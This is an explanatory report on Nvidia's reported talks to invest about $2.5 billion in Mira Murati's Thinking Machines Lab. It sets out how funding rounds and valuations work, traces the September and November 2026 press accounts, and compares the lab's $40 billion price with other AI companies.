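# Nvidia's talks to invest $2.5 billion in Thinking Machines Lab

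## The two companies and how a funding round works

Thinking Machines Lab is an American artificial intelligence (AI) developer. Nvidia is the main seller of the chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Nvidia was negotiating to invest about $2.5 billion in Thinking Machines Lab, roughly half of the $5 billion to $6 billion that the lab wanted to raise at a valuation of at least $40 billion. In November Business Insider reported a $5 billion round on similar terms, led by the venture capital firm Accel. Thinking Machines Lab has also agreed to deploy Nvidia's systems, so some of Nvidia's money could return to Nvidia as sales, an arrangement that investors call circular financing.

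### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati founded the company in San Francisco in February 2025. She was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from May 2022 to September 2024, and its interim chief executive for three days in November 2023. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) contrasted her plans with those of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, two other companies started by former OpenAI executives. Those two were more single-mindedly committed to AI more powerful than humans, while Murati wanted systems that work with people. At the launch, eWeek counted about 30 researchers and engineers, many from OpenAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became chief scientist. The company has about 100 employees in 2026.

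Murati set up Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for companies that seek a profit but also name a public benefit in their charter. The directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' returns, which gives them more legal room to turn down the most profitable course. The company can issue and sell shares like any other, so the form changes little about the purchase itself for an investor.

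Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data or tasks, through a service called Tinker. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes Tinker as a layer between model developers and GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips behind Nvidia's growth). Tinker schedules a training job across many chips, synchronizes them and recovers the job when something fails, so customers don't have to.

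In July 2026 the company also released its own model, Inkling, with open weights, so outsiders can download the trained parameters and change them. The company said Inkling "is not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted that the company's later models may not be open. Training a model takes a lot of compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, and a fine-tuning service needs chips ready whenever customers send work, so much of any money the company raises is likely to go on compute.

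### Nvidia

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, the third quarter of its fiscal 2027. Revenue was up 103 percent from a year earlier and 20 percent from the previous quarter. Net income was $65.3 billion. Chips and networking equipment for data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93 percent of the total according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024, the data-centre share was 78 percent, and revenue for the whole year was $60.9 billion, just over half of the latest quarter's. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the fourth quarter, which has an extra week.

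The reported investment is small compared with these figures. At its third-quarter rate, Nvidia earns $2.5 billion in profit in about three and a half days. It can afford the shares, so the more useful question is what else it gets for the money.

Nvidia's management has changed since the talks began. On 12 November 2026, the company announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect, and that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, would run the company until the board found a successor. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, that he thinks Kress will keep investing across the industry as Huang did, with "a little more conservatism." Osmonbekov also gave Nvidia's market value as $3.7 trillion on 18 November, down from more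 than $5 trillion the year before.

### How investors price a private company

Nvidia's shares trade on a public exchange, so anyone can look up its market value. Thinking Machines Lab is private, so it gets a valuation only when it raises money and negotiates one with investors.

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors. The company spends the cash on staff, compute and whatever else it needs. Existing shareholders sometimes sell shares at the same time, but that money goes to them. One member of the group, the lead investor, negotiates the price and main terms, examines the company's books and often takes a seat on the board. The others mostly accept what the lead has agreed. The lead often invests the most, but it doesn't have to. That matters for this deal because an investor can supply half the money in a round that another firm leads.

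The price takes the form of a valuation, and there are two of them. The pre-money valuation is the value that investors put on the company before their new money is added. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. An investor's share follows from the second:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

investor's share = investment ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose a small company has 800,000 shares. Investors agree on a pre-money valuation of $8 million, or $10 a share, and put in $2 million. The company issues them 200,000 new shares, and its post-money valuation is $10 million. The new investors together own $2 million ÷ $10 million, or 20 percent. If the lead investor put in $0.8 million and a second investor $1.2 million, the lead owns 8 percent and the second investor 12 percent, even though the lead set the price for both.

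The founder still has 400,000 shares, but the company now has a million in all, so the founder's stake has fallen from 50 percent to 40 percent. This reduction is called dilution. The founder now has a smaller share of the votes and a smaller claim on future profits. The stake is still worth $4 million, because it was half of $8 million before the round and is 40 percent of $10 million after it. Dilution costs existing shareholders money only when new investors pay less than the shares are worth.

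Press reports often give a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money, and the difference can be large. If the $8 million in the example had been the post-money figure, the company would have been worth $6 million before the round, and the same $2 million would have bought 25 percent of it. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 seed round (a company's first substantial raise) was reported both ways. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave the pre-money valuation of $10 billion, and a later Axios account gave the post-money valuation of $12 billion, which includes the roughly $2 billion the company raised.

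A valuation also tends to overstate what the whole company would sell for, because it multiplies the price of the newest shares by the number of all shares, old and new. Investors in a private round usually receive preferred shares, which give them rights that founders and employees lack, most often the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company for a disappointing sum. Older shares without that protection are worth somewhat less than the newest ones. The valuation is different from the cash a company raises, which in the example is $2 million against a valuation of $10 million.

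### Talks, term sheet, closing

Newspapers can report on a funding round at any stage. Nothing is binding during talks, so the amount and valuation can still change, investors can join or drop out, and the round may not happen at all.

If the lead investor and the company agree on the main points, they sign a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price, the amount and the rights attached to the shares. Most of a term sheet is not legally binding. The usual exceptions are a promise of confidentiality and a period, commonly some weeks, in which the company may not seek other offers. Investors seldom withdraw after signing, because fewer founders would deal with a firm known for doing so. They still can, especially if their lawyers and accountants find problems in the company's records.

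The round closes when the parties have signed the full purchase agreements, the investors have paid and the company has issued the shares. Investors don't own any of the new shares until then. Large rounds sometimes close in parts, with the lead investor paying first and others paying weeks or months later. An investor may also make later payments depend on the company meeting certain conditions. A headline figure of $5 billion can therefore mean that the company has received the full amount, or that it has received a smaller first payment and promises for the rest.

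Outsiders often have to rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg based its report on the seed round on people who asked for anonymity because the information was private. A spokesperson for Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment, and the venture firms did not comment either. The figure Axios later reported agreed with Bloomberg's, which suggests that such reports can be accurate. But they describe what the sources knew that day, and the terms of a round still under negotiation may change within a week.

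### How a developer's money reaches Nvidia

An AI developer can buy computing systems and install them in a data centre, or it can rent compute from a cloud company that has bought them. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 distinguishes direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy its products through the direct ones (Nvidia's *Segment Information* reproduces the relevant note). Server makers, distributors and cloud companies are among the direct customers, and AI model makers appear in both groups.

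When a developer rents chips, the money passes through several companies. Nvidia sells the chips either directly to a cloud company or to a server maker, which builds them into racks and sells the racks to the cloud company. The cloud company installs the racks, connects them to power and rents them to the developer by the hour or under a contract that can run for years. Nvidia has usually received its money some time before the developer pays rent, while the cloud company must wait for the rent to cover what it spent.

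Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a large-scale example. It gets its Nvidia computing capacity through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, the smaller provider CoreWeave and others, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, an analyst firm's account of remarks by Kress. Nvidia therefore records the sale of the chips Anthropic trains on as a sale to another company.

This makes the money hard for outsiders to follow. Two direct customers, which Nvidia does not name in the note, accounted for 22 and 14 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026, but readers cannot tell from those figures whose models ran on the chips. The location of a direct customer's headquarters is also a poor guide to where the end customers are. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where much of the world's server manufacturing is based, brought in $42.3 billion that year, and Nvidia estimated that 76 percent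 of the data-centre portion was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Nvidia now divides its data-centre revenue into "hyperscale", meaning the largest public clouds and consumer internet companies, and a second category for AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. The second category is growing faster. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of the filing, records third-quarter revenue of $60.1 billion for hyperscale and $47.5 billion for the second category. A year earlier, the second category's revenue was $16.1 billion, according to Nvidia's own table of quarterly revenue. Its share of data-centre revenue has risen from 31 to 44 percent. The category includes the neoclouds, which Osmonbekov describes as small firms that buy Nvidia chips and rent out the computing capacity. Companies like these have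 far less cash than Amazon or Microsoft and depend more on outside funding and on customers who can pay.

A dollar invested in a developer can bring Nvidia less than a dollar of sales, because the developer spends part of it on salaries, and part of the rent it pays a cloud company goes to electricity, buildings and profit. But the investment can also help bring about a chip order larger than itself. A developer with several billion dollars in the bank can sign a rental contract for many years, and the cloud company can borrow against that contract to buy chips now. Which effect occurs depends on the contracts, which are mostly private.

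### Why a chip seller would want the shares

If the developer does well, its shares rise in value. Meanwhile, the cash lets it keep paying for compute, much of which runs on the investor's chips. Shared engineering work also helps the investor learn early what the next models will need from its hardware. Nvidia already works this way with Anthropic, whose engineers help fit future chip designs to Anthropic's models, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

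Nvidia's executives have stressed the strategic side of such investments. According to the investor service Alpha Spread's summary of the November 2025 earnings call, they presented them as a way to spread CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's chips. The financial return has been modest by Nvidia's standards. Osmonbekov reported net gains of $1.8 billion on all its shareholdings in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, after a loss of $1 billion on the unlisted ones. Shares in Thinking Machines Lab would also be unlisted. Kisner worries that a fall in AI spending would cut Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shareholdings at the same time, leaving the company "double exposed".

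## The September 2026 talks: Nvidia to supply about half the money

The Information first reported the talks on Thursday 3 September 2026, in *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion Valuation*. Citing one person with knowledge of the fundraise, it originally said that Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a raise of at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel, already a shareholder, was in talks to lead. It revised the story, apparently the same day, to put the raise under discussion at $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. Several outlets had already published the $1 billion figure, and others published it after the revision.

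### Two versions of one story

PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, from 4 September, gives the fullest account of the first version. The lab wanted the money to train models, rent computing infrastructure and hire employees. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was at least a few hundred million dollars. Nvidia had "discussed participating", but the article gave no amount.

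The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*, from 6 September, mostly explains how two figures for the raise came to circulate at once. The revised figure was five to six times the first, while the pre-money valuation stayed at $40 billion or more. Nvidia's share was about $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The Next Web also says the revised version added Nvidia's name, but PYMNTS's account, which gives the smaller sum, already includes Nvidia in the talks. Most likely, the earlier version already named Nvidia and the revision added the amount it would invest.

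TechCrunch reported the $1 billion figure on the afternoon of 3 September, before the change, and a site called RuntimeWire also reported it that day. Tech Funding News based a full analysis on the figure on 4 September, a day after the revision. *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026) used the same figure that day. The Next Web did not think anyone had been careless. Outlets that retell another's scoop usually do so once and move on, and the original is behind a paywall, which makes a later change easy to miss. The original is also inconsistent, with "Billions" in the headline but still at least $1 billion in the summary under it.

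The first version was technically correct, because $5 billion is also "at least $1 billion". The figure became misleading when other outlets dropped "at least". Sunil describes a lab "in talks to raise $1 billion", and the PYMNTS headline does much the same, though the article keeps "at least".

At a valuation of $40 billion before the investment, new investors would own 2.4 percent of the company for $1 billion, 11.1 percent for $5 billion, or 13 percent for $6 billion. RuntimeWire had also pointed out that $1 billion is not enough to buy a gigawatt of compute, the amount of Nvidia hardware that the lab agreed in March to deploy. The Next Web agreed and found $5 billion or $6 billion more believable for such a plan. The $5 billion round that Business Insider reported in November also fits the revised range.

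Whichever sum is right, the price is high relative to revenue. The Next Web calculated that $40 billion is roughly 80 to 400 times annual revenue. The higher multiple is based on revenue of $100 million, the minimum that TechCrunch's own source gave. The lower one is based on $500 million, one reading of the "hundreds of millions" cited by Stephanie Palazzolo, one of the reporters on the original story. These revenue figures are unaudited and come from people close to the business. Amir Efrati, another reporter at The Information, called the price lower than the company had wanted but still high for a lab this young.

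### What a venture firm tells its own investors

According to The Next Web, Efrati also said on X that the detail came from what Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, had told its own investors about the round. These investors, called limited partners, include pension funds and endowments. They supply money but do not pick the companies it goes into, so a venture firm reports to them on how its holdings are doing. Such a report would typically include a new round at a much higher price.

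A briefing of this kind is decent evidence that the talks were real, that Accel and Nvidia were in them, and that the parties were discussing roughly these sums in early September. Andreessen Horowitz led the lab's 2025 seed round, and the lead investor in an early round usually negotiates a right to regular information about the company, and often a say over issuing new shares. The firm was therefore probably close enough to the talks to know the price and the participants. It also had a legal reason to be careful, because American securities rules forbid fund managers to mislead the investors in their funds.

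Andreessen Horowitz gains from a high valuation, though. At a new pre-money valuation of $40 billion, against $12 billion after the seed round, each dollar it invested in that round would be worth about $3.33 on paper, or somewhat less if the company has issued more shares since. (PYMNTS calls the new price a fourfold increase because it starts from the seed round's pre-money valuation.) Venture firms return to the same limited partners when they raise their next fund, and they like to bring those investors good news. That is more a reason to mention a round early, while it still looks promising, than to invent the figures. The $40 billion price is also below what the company had been asking for, so it is unlikely to have been invented.

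The briefing is much weaker evidence about Nvidia's side, because Andreessen Horowitz could pass on what it had heard about Nvidia's plans but does not decide them. Outsiders can't easily know whether Nvidia's management had approved the investment, whether the money would arrive at once or in parts, and whether Nvidia wanted anything besides shares in return. None of the September accounts covers these points, which matter most for judging how far Nvidia pays for its own sales.

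It was also unclear from the briefing whether the deal would happen. The Next Web noted that nobody had signed anything, and the lab's previous funding attempt, at $50 billion or more, had failed.

Every article on the size of the round relies on The Information, so repeated reports of the same figure add no evidence. The figures passed from the company to Andreessen Horowitz, then to the firm's limited partners, a reporter and finally other outlets. Words like "about" and "at least" are easily lost in retelling, and "at least" was lost when other outlets repeated the figures. Only the revenue estimate has a second source, the person who spoke to TechCrunch, who gave a lower figure.

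The companies did not confirm how much Nvidia would invest. *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation* (Park, 2026) reported that Accel and Thinking Machines Lab had not commented. According to The Next Web, Nvidia presents its involvement as support for American developers of open-source AI, a rationale that does not specify the amount.

### Who was to do what

Accel, a shareholder since the seed round, was to lead the funding round, though PYMNTS reported in September that it was still "considering" the role. No account gave the amount it would invest. If Nvidia supplied half the money, Accel and any other investors would have to provide the remaining $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

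Nvidia would contribute the most money but leave the price to Accel, probably in part because Nvidia sells chips. If it had set the valuation, outsiders could suspect it of overpaying for the shares to win or reward a hardware order. Accel sells no chips and can earn a return on the new shares only if they rise in value, so a price it negotiates is better evidence of what Thinking Machines is worth. But Accel already owns shares in the company, and a higher valuation also raises their paper value. A new lead investor with no earlier holding would have been a stronger check on the price.

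Nvidia was to be the largest contributor, supplying about half the money in the round. Without Nvidia, the lab would have to raise that money elsewhere or plan for less compute. A supplier that provides so much of a customer's funding has some influence over that customer, whoever leads the round.

Andreessen Horowitz appears in the September accounts only as an existing shareholder and as the source of the news. The Next Web, PYMNTS, Park and Sunil all mention its 2025 investment, but none reports that it was investing again. It may have been. Early investors commonly have a right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, and the firm could have joined the half of the round that Nvidia was not supplying. If it bought nothing, a 10 percent holding (an invented figure) would shrink to 8.9 percent after a $5 billion round.

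### Nvidia's new share

If Nvidia supplies half of a $5 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, its $2.5 billion would buy about 5.6 percent of the company, which would be worth $45 billion after the investment. At the top of the range, a $6 billion round would bring the post-money valuation to $46 billion, and Nvidia's $3 billion would buy about 6.5 percent.

Park wrote that Nvidia was "separately" in talks to invest about $2.5 billion, and that it was unclear whether this was part of the $5 billion to $6 billion round or in addition to it. The Next Web counts the money as part of the round. That reading is better because "about half" only makes sense as a fraction of the round, and half of $5 billion is the $2.5 billion that Park gives. Park's account also deserves less weight because Park appears to be an AI system. Forkast, which published the article, calls its bylined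 writers "minds".

The table works out both readings, on the assumption that Nvidia pays the same price per share as everyone else.

| Nvidia's investment | Total new money | Post-money valuation | Nvidia's new share | Nvidia's part of the new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion inside a $5 billion round | $5 billion | $45 billion | 5.6% | 50% |
| $3 billion inside a $6 billion round | $6 billion | $46 billion | 6.5% | 50% |
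| $2.5 billion on top of a $5 billion round | $7.5 billion | $47.5 billion | 5.3% | 33% |
| $2.5 billion on top of a $6 billion round | $8.5 billion | $48.5 billion | 5.2% | 29% |

Nvidia's stake in the company is nearly the same under either reading. If its $2.5 billion comes on top of the round, the post-money valuation is higher, so the money buys a slightly smaller stake. Nvidia's share of the new cash, shown in the last column, changes much more. If the investment is part of the round, Nvidia supplies half of the new cash that the lab can spend on compute. If it comes on top, Nvidia supplies a third or less, and the lab has up to $3.5 billion more to spend. This share is more useful than the size of the stake for judging how far Nvidia finances its own customer.

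Nvidia's stake could also change with the valuation, because $40 billion was a minimum. At a pre-money valuation of $45 billion, $2.5 billion of a $5 billion round would buy 5 percent. Mistakenly treating $40 billion as the post-money valuation would give 6.25 percent.

A share of this size would not let Nvidia run the company. Murati has voting control over the board on major corporate decisions, according to The Next Web, so even much larger investors would have limited power to overrule her. Nvidia's influence is more likely to come from the lab's need for chips and cash.

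### The shares Nvidia already held

The 5.6 percent would add to the stake Nvidia already holds from two earlier investments, the first in the 2025 seed round and the second in March 2026, when the two companies agreed on the gigawatt of compute. Outsiders cannot calculate what its total holding would be after the new round.

The seed investors together bought about 16.7 percent of the company ($2 billion ÷ $12 billion). Nvidia was one of several, and its part of the $2 billion is not public. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called Nvidia's second purchase a "significant investment" in the March announcement but gave neither an amount nor a valuation. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) confirms that Nvidia did not provide terms.

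Nvidia's total stake would depend on the company's valuation in March as well as the amount Nvidia invested then. If Nvidia had invested $500 million as the only buyer, it would have bought 4 percent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, or 1.2 percent at $40 billion. The new $5 billion raise would leave existing shareholders with 40/45 of their former percentage, reducing those holdings to about 3.6 percent and 1.1 percent. With the new 5.6 percent, Nvidia would own roughly 9.1 percent or 6.7 percent, before counting whatever remains of its seed shares. New shares for employees would lower both figures a little further.

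## The November 2026 round led by Accel

On 5 November 2026, two months after the first reports of talks, Business Insider reported that Thinking Machines Lab was close to raising $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, in a round led by Accel. The article cited several unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, according to Realiteti's Albanian-language summary, *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026).

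The Chinese technology site DoNews, however, reported in *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* that Thinking Machines Lab itself had announced the start of a new round. This is probably a mistake, since DoNews labels the text as machine-generated and the item quotes no company statement. The company did release a new model on 5 November, and DoNews covers the model and the round in one short paragraph, so the software may have combined a company announcement with a press report. A round that was only starting in November would also be hard to reconcile with the talks in September.

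### November's terms beside September's

| Term | September 2026 (The Information, revised version) | November 2026 (Business Insider) |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $5 billion to $6 billion | $5 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | At least $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Post-money valuation | At least $45 billion | About $45 billion |
| Lead investor | Accel, in talks to lead | Accel |
| Nvidia's part | About half, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion | No figure in the summaries |
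| Stage | Talks, nothing signed | Close to completion |

The November figures match the bottom of each September range, so Thinking Machines Lab apparently neither gained nor lost on price or amount in two months of negotiation. The newer figures are also better supported, because Business Insider had several sources of its own, while most September articles repeated The Information. Some of those sources may work for the same investors, but two newsrooms have now reported nearly the same terms.

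No November source confirms Nvidia's reported $2.5 billion investment, and neither Realiteti nor DoNews mentions Nvidia. The figure still depends on The Information's report, cautiously headlined "Nvidia Discusses $2.5 Billion Investment in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab".

The unchanged size of the round is weak evidence that Nvidia is still taking part. If Nvidia had dropped out, Accel and the others would have had to find another $2.5 billion or settle for a smaller round. But if Nvidia's money was to be in addition to the $5 billion, as Park thought possible, the November figure isn't evidence either way.

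### Whether the round has closed

As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported that the round had closed. The legal work on a large round often takes several weeks, and companies like to choose when they announce one, so a month without news is not in itself a bad sign.

Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, gives the lab's total funding as $2 billion in a profile that also covers the model released on 5 November. The total is a poor guide to what the lab has received, including whether the new money had arrived, because it leaves out Nvidia's investment in March, whose amount neither company disclosed.

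A Form D filing could settle part of the question. American companies that sell shares privately usually file this short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. It gives the size of the offering and the amount sold so far, so it would show whether the investors were paying in parts. It doesn't give a valuation or list the buyers, so it wouldn't show Nvidia's contribution. Some companies use an exemption that doesn't require the form, so a missing filing wouldn't prove that the round was still open.

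Outsiders were also unsure whether Thinking Machines Lab's earlier $50 billion round had ever closed. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, cited this as an example of the "really bad" public reporting on the company.

### The revenue behind the price

Judgments of the price usually start with annual revenue of more than $100 million. TechCrunch reported that figure in September 2026, citing a person with knowledge of the company's finances. Sunil describes it as a run rate, or annualised revenue. A run rate of $100 million could mean that the company took in about $8.3 million in its latest month.

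Thinking Machines' actual revenue over the previous twelve months was almost certainly lower than its run rate, because Tinker, its main source of income, became generally available only in December 2025. Tinker's customers pay for the compute they use, so a few large training jobs can raise one month's revenue and then end. This makes the run rate a less reliable guide than it would be for a business that sells annual subscriptions.

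A run rate of $100 million gives a multiple of 400, the top of The Next Web's range. If the "few hundred million dollars" that The Information reported means $300 million, the multiple is about 133.

FutureSearch estimates a run rate of $125 million to $175 million in autumn 2026, which gives a multiple of about 230 to 320. The firm worked from the same press reports, so its estimate is not independent evidence. It had found no credible revenue figure from before September. The multiple therefore depends on two anonymous accounts that differ by a factor of three or more, and nobody has published audited figures to check them against.

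### What investors paid for other AI companies

Investors were paying high prices across the industry that autumn. The table compares Thinking Machines Lab with four other private companies. Some valuations may include the money being raised, so small differences between them mean little.

| Company | Valuation in autumn 2026 | Earlier valuation | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | $40 billion, close to completion | $12 billion, July 2025 | More than $100 million (run rate) |
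| Modal | $15.75 billion, completed | $4.65 billion, five months earlier | More than $1 billion (run rate) |
| Cognition | $70 billion to $80 billion, under consideration | $48 billion, September 2026 | Not known |
| Physical Intelligence | About $20 billion, in talks | Not known | None yet |
| Flapping Airplanes | $6 billion, completed | About $1.5 billion, January 2026 | Not known |

Modal, an AI cloud company, is the most useful comparison because Accel led its round too. Accel paid less than 16 times Modal's revenue, based on the terms Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. Modal and Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker both earn money when customers run work on rented chips, yet Accel is apparently ready to pay between 5 and 25 times as much for each dollar of the lab's revenue.

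At Modal's multiple, a company with $100 million in revenue would be worth about $1.6 billion, and one with $500 million about $7.9 billion. Tinker's present sales therefore don't explain most of the $40 billion valuation. Investors must be counting on much higher sales, the company's own models, or what its researchers might do next.

Investors are funding other research teams as well. Physical Intelligence, which makes AI for robots, was seeking at least $1 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and compute. It raised $1 billion from investors led by Index and Lux, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). In this group, a lab with any revenue looks fairly solid. Thinking Machines Lab is valued at twice as much as Physical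 Intelligence and nearly seven times as much as Flapping Airplanes.

The lab's valuation has also risen more slowly than some of the others. It grew about 3.3 times in 16 months, while Modal's grew slightly more than that in five months and Flapping Airplanes' grew fourfold in nine. Dina (2026) reported in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* that by the end of October, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was considering a valuation at least 45 percent higher than in September. Thinking Machines Lab's reported valuation did not change over roughly the same weeks. Investors seem to have been more careful with the lab than with the companies whose valuations rose fastest.

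Thinking Machines Lab is also still small compared with the leaders. OpenAI was reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times the lab's $40 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). An investor who thinks the lab has even a modest chance of joining the leaders could find that price cheap.

By these comparisons, the price was normal for the autumn of 2026, but investors may have been overpaying for all of these companies.

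### What would have to happen for $40 billion to pay off

Growth is the main argument for the price. Tinker went from general availability to a run rate above $100 million in about nine months, and any company growing that fast looks expensive relative to its current revenue. At Modal's multiple, the lab would need about $2.5 billion of annual revenue to be worth $40 billion. If its revenue tripled every year, it would pass that level in the third year starting from $100 million, or in the second year starting from $500 million.

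But investors in the round would only have roughly broken even at that point, because they are buying at a post-money valuation of $45 billion. To triple their money, they need the company to be worth $135 billion, even if it never issues another share. At the same multiple, that would take about $8.6 billion in annual revenue, 86 times the figure from TechCrunch's source.

Thinking Machines Lab also has to provide the chips that run Tinker customers' jobs, a large cost that leaves it with less of each dollar of revenue than an ordinary software company would keep. If it cuts prices to win customers, revenue could grow quickly without bringing in much profit.

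FutureSearch considers Thinking Machines Lab the most business-like of the six young labs it studied, with a service that people use and the largest compute commitment. But it also suspects that trying to make money lowers the lab's chance of building the most advanced models. If so, the two main reasons for paying $40 billion conflict. A profitable fine-tuning business is the more likely outcome, but it would probably be worth much less than $40 billion for some years, while a frontier lab could be worth far more.

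Investors also seem to have had doubts. The company had sought a valuation of $50 billion or more in its earlier attempt, and several of its founders have left. The Next Web wrote that Accel would have to want the company at a price its peers had walked away from. This is slightly overstated, because those investors had turned down a price at least 25 percent higher, and some of them might have accepted $40 billion.

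Preferred shares usually carry rights that make the investment less risky than it looks from the price. Suppose the new investors can take back their $5 billion before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and someone later buys the company for $10 billion, less than a quarter of its valuation. Their 11.1 percent stake would be worth only $1.1 billion, but they could claim the full $5 billion instead. The terms of the lab's new shares are not public and may differ from this common arrangement. The protection also helps only if someone buys the company, and by then the company may have spent the cash on compute.

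### Why Accel leads while Nvidia may pay more

Accel doesn't appear to have publicly explained why it is leading the round. As an existing shareholder, it should know the company better than a new investor would, but it also has conflicting interests in the price. A higher price would make its existing shares look more valuable but get it fewer new shares for the same money.

Accel's interest in a lower valuation is probably stronger than its interest in a higher one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Accel put $200 million into the seed round for 1.67 percent of the company, and now invests $1 billion of the $5 billion. It would end up with about 3.7 percent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, or about 4.3 percent at $30 billion.

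The lower price is better for Accel in this case because it is buying a larger share of the round than it owned of the company beforehand. If its share of the round were smaller than its existing 1.67 percent stake, meaning an investment of less than about $83 million, it would end up with a larger stake at the higher price. Accel therefore has a reason to bargain if it is investing a large sum, but the size of its investment is not public. Large venture firms also often make late investments from a separate fund, in which case a high price would help the limited partners in the older fund at the expense of those in the newer one.

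A venture firm may lead a round without being its largest investor because it has less money to put into any one company. Many funds limit a single investment to between 10 and 20 percent of their capital. At those limits, a $2.5 billion investment would require a fund of $12.5 billion to $25 billion, which is very large for venture capital. Nvidia invests from its own profits and has no such limit.

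Nvidia also has an accounting reason to let someone else set the price. Under American rules, a supplier that pays more than fair value for a customer's shares must generally treat the excess as a discount on the goods it sells the customer and subtract it from revenue. A price that Accel negotiated and paid itself would help Nvidia show its auditors that it had not overpaid.

Nvidia's money may still have affected that price. If Nvidia takes half of a $5 billion round, Accel and other investors who mainly want a financial return have to supply only $2.5 billion. Without Nvidia, the lab would have to sell them twice as many shares and might have to lower the price. The $40 billion valuation is therefore better evidence of what these investors would pay for about 5.6 percent of the company than for the full 11.1 percent.

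## The 2025 seed round and the failed attempt at $50 billion

Thinking Machines Lab had sought money from investors twice before the current round. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. A few months later it sought a valuation of $50 billion or more but didn't get it.

### Two billion dollars before a product

The seed talks were under way by April 2025, two months after the company's launch, and Murati announced the round, led by Andreessen Horowitz, on 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) lists Nvidia, Accel, the software company ServiceNow, Cisco's venture arm, the trading firm Jane Street and AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, as investors. Bloomberg adds the venture firm Conviction Partners. Because both Nvidia and AMD bought shares, the seed investment probably did not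 commit the lab to Nvidia's hardware.

The company had no product and said little about what it would make. Some funds declined to invest because Murati's pitch contained nothing about products or financial plans, as McKay reported in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. The minimum investment was $50 million, enough for about 0.4 percent of the company. The government of Albania, Murati's home country, evidently got an exception, since it invested $10 million.

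Investors were mostly paying for the team. They had already put a higher valuation, $32 billion, on Safe Superintelligence, which raised $2 billion, also without a product. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Murati promised to show something in the "next couple months", and Thinking Machines released Tinker as a limited beta in October.

### Murati's voting rights

According to details The Information obtained in spring 2025 from documents sent to potential investors, Murati's board vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors would have four in total. Investors could not outvote her by adding directors, because her vote would grow with the board.

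The Information reported in a follow-up that, in practice, she can block decisions such as accepting an offer for the company, firing executives or setting their pay. Lawyers told the reporter that this much control was unprecedented.

The whole founding team has an advantage in shareholder votes, which are separate from board votes and are usually held to elect directors and approve a sale. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, relayed The Information's finding that the team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. If the team held just 1 percent of the shares, it would outvote everyone else by 100 to 99. This part of the arrangement has precedents, including the blood-testing company Theranos, which gave insiders 100 votes a share, as Lee reported in *Inside Private Tech Voting Structures*. Thinking Machines Lab has not said publicly what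 happens to the extra votes when a member of the team leaves. If departing members keep them, some now belong to people who work for its competitors.

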